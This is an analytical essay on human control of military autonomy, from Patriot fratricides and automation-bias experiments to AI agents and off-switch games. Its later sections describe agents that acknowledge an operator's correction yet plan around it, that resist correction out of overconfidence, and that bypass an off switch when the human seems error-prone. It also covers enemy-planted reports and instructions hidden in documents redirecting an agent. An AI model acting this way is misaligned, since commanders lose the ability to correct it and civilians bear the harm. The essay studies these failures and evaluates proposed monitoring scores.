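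Enemy jamming can also prevent operators from stopping drones that do have a link. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents human control. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* relays a Ukrainian claim that drones used AI to find and strike aircraft after losing their signal. If a drone keeps attacking without a link, its operators can stop it only before the jamming starts, and the enemy chooses when that happens. A drone designed to hold fire without a link avoids this problem.

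The strike in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented, though much of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Russian drones attacked a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The specialists also found small Nvidia computers that held code and images of the terrain. They said the code listed the kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack.

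Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the New York Times's photographs were its Jetson Orin modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. This identifies the hardware but doesn't show what the software did. Meduza says the Times showed no wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, although its reporters saw two other drones. Russia has not publicly confirmed the autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India.

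A missing antenna is also weaker evidence of autonomy than it first appears, because operators in Ukraine steer some drones through fibre-optic cables, which don't need a radio antenna for control. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes the missing antennas, together with the computers, as "one indication" of autonomy. The stored terrain images and target code make the Ukrainian explanation the more likely one.

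On that account, people sent the drone to the petrol station and its software picked the aim point, apparently some propane tanks. Before reaching them, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. An operator with live video might have steered round the building or broken off the attack. But the people who launched the drone had chosen a petrol station in a city, and there is no evidence that they wanted to stop. If the investigators are right, the case shows only that nobody could have stopped the drone by radio after launch.

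Weapons like this also weaken the slower feedback loops. Small Wars Journal warns that they may leave no operator logs or video for a later review. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators learned how the drones worked because some failed to explode and their data wasn't encrypted. The Russian unit that launched them may have learned less about the result than the Ukrainians did.

### Buying time

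Commanders and designers can make a timely stop more likely by warning the operator earlier, assigning each operator fewer machines, shrinking the search area or delaying attacks, though each measure has drawbacks.

In the one-munition example, a warning 15 seconds before the dive made the difference between a failed stop and a successful one. In those 15 seconds a parked launcher stays where it is, but one driving at 60 km/h moves 250 m. Earlier warnings may also be less reliable, because the munition is farther away and has a poorer view. If false alarms double the number of requests, eight munitions take up 142% of an operator's time instead of 71%, and the earlier warning does more harm than good.

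Assigning each operator four munitions instead of eight cuts the share of late stop orders from 57% to 21%, but the mission then needs three operators instead of one. Armies often want autonomy because they are short of people, and The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian frontline units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength. A commander with one operator can launch the munitions four at a time, but three 40-minute searches take two hours, and the target launchers may have fired or left by then.

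A smaller area contains fewer vehicles that could cause confusion, and the operator can study it beforehand. Suppose this shortens the decision from ten seconds to three. The sequence then takes 14 seconds, just inside the 15-second dive, and 12 munitions take 60% of the operator's time. But munitions crowded into a small area may all find the same vehicle at once and send the operator 12 requests together. Sending fewer munitions avoids that.

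Whether to delay an attack depends on what the delay costs. Let *p* again be the share of attacks that would be wrong, *W* the harm from a wrong attack and *M* the cost of missing a right one. Let *c* be the share of wrong attacks that the operator catches in the extra time, and *q* the chance that a genuine target escapes or does its damage meanwhile. Waiting is better when

*cpW* > *q*(1 − *p*)*M*.

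Waiting for the operator is worth it if *q*, the chance of missing the target by waiting, is below 28%. This assumes that 10% of attacks would be wrong, that a wrong attack is five times as bad as a missed one, and that the operator catches half of the mistakes. A launcher parked under a net, with no sign that its crew is preparing to fire, probably meets that condition. A missile ten seconds from a ship does not, because *q* is close to 100%. The Cipher Brief makes a similar distinction without the arithmetic and would reserve human approval for slow decisions with high stakes.

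The calculation is most sensitive to *c*, which is hard to know before a mission. If the operator approves whatever the munition proposes, *c* is zero, and the extra seconds only give real targets time to get away.

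## Why supervisors often do not intervene

Even with 30 seconds' warning before a munition hits, no other requests waiting and a working abort button, the operator in the invented mission may let a bad attack go ahead. The operator may have stopped paying attention, may trust the software over other evidence, or may know too little about what is happening to object. Some operators also expect more trouble for losing a target than for following the software when it is wrong.

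### Attention on a long watch

In 2003, crews of Patriot, a US air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led the follow-up study of the shootings, quotes this question in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and answers that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that designers shouldn't rely on people to do it.

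Experiments partly support him. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had volunteers supervise a group of simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours. The software needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they were distracted almost half the time. But four of the five best performers were also distracted for more than a third of the session. One of them came within 1% of the top score by looking back at the screen at regular intervals. This works if a problem can wait until the next glance, but a 15-second dive could begin and end between glances.

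Operators who are too busy also become less aware of what is happening. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was happening. The results suggest that performance drops once operators are busy about 70% of the time, which is roughly how busy eight munitions keep the operator in the invented mission.

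### A Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

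The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq war. The Tornado was descending at night towards its base in Kuwait. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

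The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice spotting false alarms.

The crew also knew less than their screen suggested. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were meant to cover types from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification signals. The battery could use the other signal, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The lack of a reply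 was therefore weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown, along with the firing doctrine and the crew's training.

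### An F/A-18 near Karbala

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order removed the last barrier to firing, and the system launched an interceptor. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

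*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes a different account from Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each one's report made the others more confident. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. If the same interference affected both batteries, their agreement was little stronger evidence than a single report.

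Another crew held fire that night. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television report by a journalist who had earlier travelled with the battery that fired, takes the details from unnamed sources. They said the crew of a battery about 100 miles further south saw White's lead aircraft turn into a missile symbol and received an order to launch. The officers there had more time, waited to examine the flight data and did not shoot. At the forward battery, an operator could have pressed a tab to check whether the target was flying as fast as a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone did.

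The following day, the forward battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but they held back because they no longer trusted the system. The sources believed that the symbols were friendly aircraft. If they were right, the crew had learned from White's death to intervene.

### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had shown the software confusing one kind of target with another, but operators' training didn't include this information. Riggs's team saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen them too, but nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines.

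Training made matters worse. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had faded. In its inquiry, the Army criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

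Hawley calls the result *automation bias*, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's advice that leads people to monitor the machine less and overlook evidence that it is wrong. He had a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about the problem in 1992 and the shootings seemed to prove him right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, also found that crews had learned to trust the system.

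That trust was especially risky because friendly aircraft were so common. The board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of all alarms would have been wrong. At one flight in 1,000, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, and 82% of all alarms would have been wrong. A crew told that the system is right 99.9% of the time may not realise that most missile warnings could still be false.

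### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second shooting by taking away the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot didn't launch again during the campaign. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar limits remained.

The Army later gave battalion headquarters satellite radios and changed the software to identify aircraft better, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The British recommended testing each aircraft's transponder by radio after take-off and making sure every failure triggers a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, which meant new software, displays and training.

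Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now admits Patriot can be wrong. Trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But the Army had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

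Poor information can also delay a stop on a ship with a full crew. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports the Navy's findings. The data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, the identification equipment had a history of faults, and the jets appeared as "unknown". Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. A faster order might not have saved the jet, since the ship launched both missiles within about a minute, but it would have protected other aircraft.

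### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The Patriot cases can't show how common automation bias is, because investigators studied them after they had gone wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

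This suggests that a short course could make operators more trusting without improving their judgment. Horowitz and Kahn didn't prove this, because they measured what people already knew and didn't train anyone. Their participants were also members of the public who faced no danger.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), more than 500 people across two experiments viewed images, decided whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its objections contained no information. People still reversed their decisions most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. They saw each image only briefly and couldn't look again, which probably made them more willing to defer. An operator with live video might defer less often.

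Supervisors may also become less vigilant as a system proves reliable. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a literature review and 14 expert interviews that human oversight weakens as AI agents become useful. People read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This fits Hawley's account of the Army after the 1991 war, but it is expert judgement, and the paper gives no rate of decline.

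### Lavender and the 20-second check

In other cases, the organisation may require little checking. For +972 Magazine's *"Lavender"*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the software listed as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

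According to the officers, the army knew from a manual check of several hundred cases that the system was wrong about 10% of the time, but still approved it for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour shifts. Confirming that someone is male would not reveal most of the mistakes, because a civilian man would pass.

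The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check the reported 20-second reviews or 10% error rate. Even with such rules in place, a busy unit may examine targets much more briefly than the rules require.

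If the officers are right, even an alert officer who asked only the approved question would have let the same mistakes through, so drifting attention wasn't the problem. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. They list what real control needs, including time, freedom to choose, and an adequate understanding of both the situation and the system. By the officers' account, Lavender's reviewers lacked time. The people who fired on the Tornado had a minute, but they lacked adequate understanding.

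### The cost of being the one who stopped it

An operator may expect more blame for stopping a good attack than for allowing a bad one, because stopping is visibly the operator's own decision, while a bad attack can be blamed on the software that recommended it. By the earlier comparison of harms, if a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a missed one, the operator should stop whenever the chance of a mistake seems above 10%. Suppose instead that the operator wants to minimize blame, and expects four times as much for a needless stop as for a wrong attack that the software recommended. The operator would then stop only when the chance of a mistake seems above 80% (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). An operator who is 50% sure that the vehicle is a crane would let the munition hit it, although the commander would want the attack stopped.

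The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an article on the law of armed conflict, argues that states must provide an override and also tell people that intervening is desirable, because people will doubt their own judgement when it differs from the machine's. This doubt will grow as the machine gets better. The article's example is a Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of an incoming nuclear strike, even though his computers rated the warning as highly reliable.

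But the article also proposes that states penalise people whose intervention was unjustified and made things worse. It would exempt anyone who acted reasonably on what they knew, whatever the result. The rule is fair in principle, but the operator has to decide in seconds, without knowing how a board with months to study the records will define "reasonable".

The Patriot record shows how hard such judgements are. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the board knew what the target was. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, warn that a supervisor without enough time or awareness is not in control and becomes the scapegoat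 for a badly designed system.

In that case, the threatened penalty was for failing to stop, which doesn't fit the theory that armies mostly punish needless stops. I know of no study that measures how fear of blame changes operators' decisions with real weapons. The 80% threshold therefore only illustrates the mechanism, and the real figure may be much lower.

### Drills, protection and displays

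The most promising remedy is to let operators see the system fail in training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this with 24 people running a simulated process-control system. Software diagnosed faults for them, and participants who had seen it make a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly. However, the training didn't reliably prevent people from following wrong advice, and such a small laboratory study is limited evidence for how to train soldiers.

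The Defense Science Board made a similar recommendation for Patriot, asking for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In the invented mission, an instructor could insert a crane into a simulated feed without telling the operator. If one real attack in 100 were wrong, an operator with 12 attacks per mission would see a mistake about once in eight missions, which is too seldom to learn from, but every drill can include one. Drills should also include genuine launchers that look odd, or trainees will learn to stop every attack.

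Such drills depend on knowing how the system fails, so an army that wants to train with real faults has to record them first. Before the invasion of Iraq, the manufacturer's trainer couldn't reproduce Patriot's false tracks for practice, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders worked when White died.

Protecting people who stop a system is comparatively easy. A commander can state before the mission that nobody will be punished for stopping the system in good faith, and can have reviewers judge the decision only on what the operator's screen showed. Boardman and McNeish also call for ways to report mistakes and losses of control. The protection has to cover needless stops, because otherwise an operator in doubt still has a reason not to intervene. Reviewers should still count needless stops, since a rise may mean that the software or the training has got worse.

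Better displays could have helped both Patriot crews. The screen marked the target with a missile symbol, and checking its speed took an extra step. A display could show conflicting evidence beside the symbol, such as the target flying at an aircraft's speed, or note that the lack of a reply means little because some codes are missing. A confidence score is less useful because the software may give a high score to a wrong identification.

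Explanations alone may not be enough to stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice about swapping ingredients in meals. Some saw simple explanations, while others had to do something that made them think, such as deciding for themselves before seeing the advice. Making people think reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked it less. It also takes time. A crew with a minute could judge a track's speed and height before the software reveals its label, but a crew with ten seconds probably couldn't.

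### When intervening makes things worse

Human intervention does not always improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them on civilian tasks. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

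The standby order issued after Patriot shot down the Tornado was a human safeguard, but it gave "ready" a second meaning that the tactical director missed. Hawley warns that operators who trust automation too little could lose to a large missile attack because they wouldn't let the system act quickly enough.

Whether an override helps depends on how many correct attacks it stops. Suppose software proposes 200 attacks, of which ten are wrong. An operator who catches half the mistakes but also stops 10% of the correct attacks prevents five wrong attacks and 19 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong attack is at least 3.8 times as bad as stopping a correct one, which may well be true near a village. For a crew defending a city against missiles, stopping 19 correct attacks could let 19 missiles explode. That crew would do better to decide in advance when automatic fire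 is allowed and to look for errors between waves.

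## When an AI agent accepts a correction but does not follow it

An operator's intervention works only if it changes what the system does. A Patriot launcher on standby stays on standby because it has no plan of its own. An AI agent that receives a correction makes a new plan, which may follow the wording of the order but still lead to much the same result as the old one.

Armed forces are already developing such software for planning. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that aims to give military planners AI-assisted planning, decision support and automated workflows. The article warns that later agents could influence or even make battlefield decisions and need a human only for final approval. Suppose that in the invented mission, an agent chooses where each of the 12 munitions searches and which vehicle it attacks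 next, while the operator supervises the agent.

### Six ways to lose control of an agent

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six failures that come from the abilities that make an agent useful, such as interpreting a goal, planning, and working with other agents. Sahoo is a fellow of an AI safety mentoring programme in Cambridge. The paper is a proposal, not a study of systems in service.

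*Interpretive divergence* is a gap between what an order means to the commander and what it means to the agent. A commander tells an agent to "secure the bridge", intending it to watch the approaches. An enemy has planted a report about a lorry bomb, and after reading it the agent takes "secure" to include attacking lorries. The order is genuine and nobody has broken into the radio link. Spoofed sensors or instructions hidden in a document that the agent reads can have the same effect.

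An agent also forms beliefs about the battlefield and assigns a confidence level to each, which can lead to *belief resistance*. Suppose the agent estimates a 99% chance that a vehicle is a launcher. The operator says it is a crane, and the software treats the operator as a witness who is right 90% of the time. The odds that it is a launcher fall from 99:1 to 11:1, so the agent still estimates a 92% chance and carries on. This is a correct way to weigh evidence, but the operator meant to give an order. The original 99% may also be too high if it came from dozens of images processed by the same faulty recognition software.

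An agent preparing a strike might reserve airspace, move a fuel convoy and send coordinates to an artillery unit. It has permission for each step, but by the time the operator looks at the whole plan, calling it off would leave the convoy exposed. Sahoo calls this *commitment irreversibility*.

*State divergence* develops over long missions. On a six-hour patrol, an agent may change its route four times. If the operator knows only about the first change and orders the agent to "go back to the previous route", it will return to a route the operator has never seen.

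*Cascade severance* needs several agents. An enemy takes over one drone, which starts sending odd messages. Its neighbours respond by rejecting any order they can't verify, including genuine ones from the operator. This makes them look suspicious to drones further away, which also start rejecting orders they can't verify. Each drone's response is reasonable on its own, but together they cause the operator to lose control of the whole group.

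### An order that the agent plans around

The remaining failure, *correction absorption*, is hard to spot because the agent does accept the order. After the first munition hits the crane, the operator sees three similar vehicles in a quarry and orders the agent not to attack anything there. The agent acknowledges the order and repeats it correctly. But its goal is still to destroy launchers, and its records still list all three vehicles as launchers. It sends two munitions to the road outside the quarry and hits two of the cranes as they drive away. Nothing has exploded in the quarry, so the agent's log shows full compliance.

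The agent can do this without a motive, because planning software searches for a way to reach its goal within its constraints, and the order only added a constraint. A human subordinate would probably have realized that the operator thought the vehicles were cranes.

Sahoo's claim that older automation has no equivalent seems too strong, because a thermostat does something similar. If someone opens a window to cool a room but leaves the dial at 20 °C, the heating works harder and cancels much of the effect. Turning down the dial would work, because it changes the goal. In the quarry, the operator ruled out one action but did not change the goal or correct the mistaken belief. An order to treat the three vehicles as civilian, wherever they went, would have been harder for the agent to work around.

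Sahoo proposes to detect absorption with a *correction impact ratio*:

*CIR* = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour.

A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means it changed almost nothing. The ratio depends on which behaviour people measure. The operator wanted attacks on these vehicles to fall from three to none, and they fell to two, so the ratio is one third. If the staff count only attacks inside the quarry, these fell from three to none and the ratio is 1. Whoever sets up the measurement has to think to include attacks on the road, which the operator overlooked when giving the order.

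Before deployment, Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones. If the ratio counted munitions, an abort that stopped 11 of the 12 munitions would pass.

### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't work against them. Corrigibility is hard to build into an agent that pursues a goal, because the agent can't reach the goal once someone switches it off. This gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

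Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that may help or harm a human. It wants what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch.
- It can propose the action and wait, while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.
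- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that a vehicle is a launcher, and that an attack is worth +10 if it is and −20 if it is not. Attacking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the good attack and stop the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10, or 9. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the human's decision adds information that the robot lacks.

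Now let the human make the wrong decision at rate *e*, whether the attack is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. People make more mistakes in a hurry, so a short deadline weakens the agent's incentive to wait as well as the operator's judgment. If an operator with 30 seconds is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 7.9 and the agent should wait. If the same operator is wrong 25% of the time with only five seconds, waiting is worth 6.25 and the agent does better by going ahead.

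The agent's confidence matters even more. If it puts the chance of a bad attack at 1% instead of 10%, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Waiting is then better only if the operator's error rate is below 2%, which few people could manage. A wrongly confident agent therefore has the least reason to wait, even though it most needs correcting. The operator in the quarry example faces an agent like this.

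Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an agent should always defer. Their example is that a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also model human error more realistically, with a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any robot beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing an error-prone human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, so designers should avoid machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty.

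Designers can't simply make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that overstates its doubts will ask about everything or do nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the agent has, and a munitions planner with 12 aircraft and dozens of vehicles has a great many.

### When the agent knows more than the operator

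The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. In a military operation, the agent may receive 12 video feeds while the operator watches one. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent may do better by sometimes bypassing even a human who always reasons well.

In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person's computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the two systems, equally likely to be either, and only the AI knows which.

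| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new system** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person should allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, where running it would lose 1 on average. The pair then earn an average of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they earn 1.75. Bypassing the human earns more because mistakes with old code lose little, and the person would often have refused that code unnecessarily.

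The obvious remedies may backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or adding a channel that carries only short messages can make the AI defer less often. The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, but a commander would find it hard to know everything that an AI with 12 cameras does.

These games also assume that the agent loses nothing by waiting, but a launcher may drive off while the agent waits for an answer. If the delay reduces the payoff by *c*, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e* − *c* in the earlier example. With an operator who is wrong 10% of the time, the agent should wait only if *c* is below 0.9.

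The games model an agent that calculates expected values correctly and shares the human's interests. Agents built on language models learn their behaviour in training and may be more or less obedient than the games predict. The argument is still a reason not to rely on an agent's incentives alone. An agent cannot disable a switch outside its reach, but it can still plan around the corrections that come before anyone uses the switch.

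### A score for human control

Sahoo proposes measuring how well people control an agent while it runs, using a number that a commander can read on a dashboard. A test before deployment might give a correction impact ratio of 0.95, but after several hours of contaminated data the ratio could fall to 0.4 without anyone noticing.

The number, called the Control Quality Score, combines six measures, one for each failure. Each runs from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

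| Measure | Formula | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | *n*₁ = 1 − average distance between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation | 0.7 |
| Correction | *n*₂ = *CIR* / target ratio, up to 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief | *n*₃ = 1 − largest belief gap / maximum gap | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | *n*₄ = 1 − budget spent / total budget | 0.3 |
| Synchronisation | *n*₅ = 1 − time since last checkpoint / maximum time | 0.5 |
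| Group coherence | *n*₆ = responsive and obedient agents / all agents | 0.7 |

The score is the lowest of the six:

*CQS* = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆).

To test interpretation, operators write down what they mean by a set of instructions, and evaluators compare this with what the agent does. The distance between the two ranges from 0, if they match, to 1, if they have nothing in common. A belief gap is the difference between the agent's and the operator's confidence in one fact. If the agent is 80% sure that a vehicle is a launcher and the operator is 30% sure, the gap is 0.5. If both are 90% sure and both are wrong, the gap is zero, so close agreement doesn't mean the target is correct.

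The *irreversibility budget* limits how much an agent can do that nobody can undo. Reading a database counts as 0 towards the limit, and sending an authorisation to release a weapon counts as 1. The commander sets the limit, and an agent that reaches it must stop and ask. At each checkpoint, the agent summarises its plans and commitments, and the operator confirms or corrects them.

Group coherence depends partly on *control probes*. The system sends small, harmless corrections, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and checks whether each agent obeys. The probes must look like ordinary commands, or an agent could obey them and ignore the corrections that matter. Sahoo expects an agent to start ignoring small corrections before large ones. An agent might instead ignore large ones first, because it may have a lot of evidence against giving up a target but none against turning a sensor.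 Before relying on probes, an army would have to test which corrections agents ignore first.

The score then decides how much the agent may do by itself:

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues |
| 0.6–0.8 | Elevated | Staff add checkpoints and probes |
| 0.4–0.6 | Restricted | The agent may take only reversible actions |
| 0.2–0.4 | Minimal | The agent holds its position, and a human must authorise each action |
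| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, holds position or powers down |

Software outside the agent enforces these limits. The steps let a commander act on weak evidence, which is harder with a single stop control. An operator who is half sure that something is wrong may hesitate to abort a mission but will probably agree to a few more checkpoints.

### Eight drones at a river crossing

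Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Checkpoints are due every 15 minutes, and each drone has an irreversibility budget of 5.

| Minute | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | *n*₄ | *n*₅ | *n*₆ | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 | Elevated |
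| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0.86 | Normal |

By minute 23, an enemy has fed the drones false sensor data showing a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones register high confidence that the target is there, although the operator hasn't endorsed that conclusion. The commander adds checkpoints and sends those three drones a probe.

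At minute 28, the commander orders all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third, which has gathered the most false evidence, acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The system then limits all eight drones to reversible actions.

Five minutes later, the commander orders a partial *belief reset* for the third drone. The system sets the drone's confidence in the disputed items to a neutral value, and the drone rebuilds its beliefs about them from sources the operator has verified. The system also flags the false data feed for the other drones. The next probe gives a correction ratio of 0.88, and by minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

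The minimum works better here than an average of the six measures would. The average would have been 0.87 at minute 23, which counts as normal, so the false target would have gone unnoticed at first. At minute 28 it would have been 0.78, which is too high to trigger any restriction, even though the drone had ignored most of its order.

### What the arithmetic reveals

The scenario shows that the formulas are inconsistent with one another in several places. It can't show that the score would work, because Sahoo chose the events and the readings.

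The target used to calculate the correction measure seems to change during the scenario. At minute 0, the ratio and the measure are both 0.92, so the target must be 1. At minute 28, the ratio is 0.4 but the measure is 0.67, which requires a target of 0.6. At minute 33, the target is 1 again. Sahoo may have used 0.6 because it is the certification threshold for moderate corrections, but the scenario includes no explanation for the change. With a target of 1 throughout, the measure at minute 28 would have been 0.4, the bottom of the restricted level.

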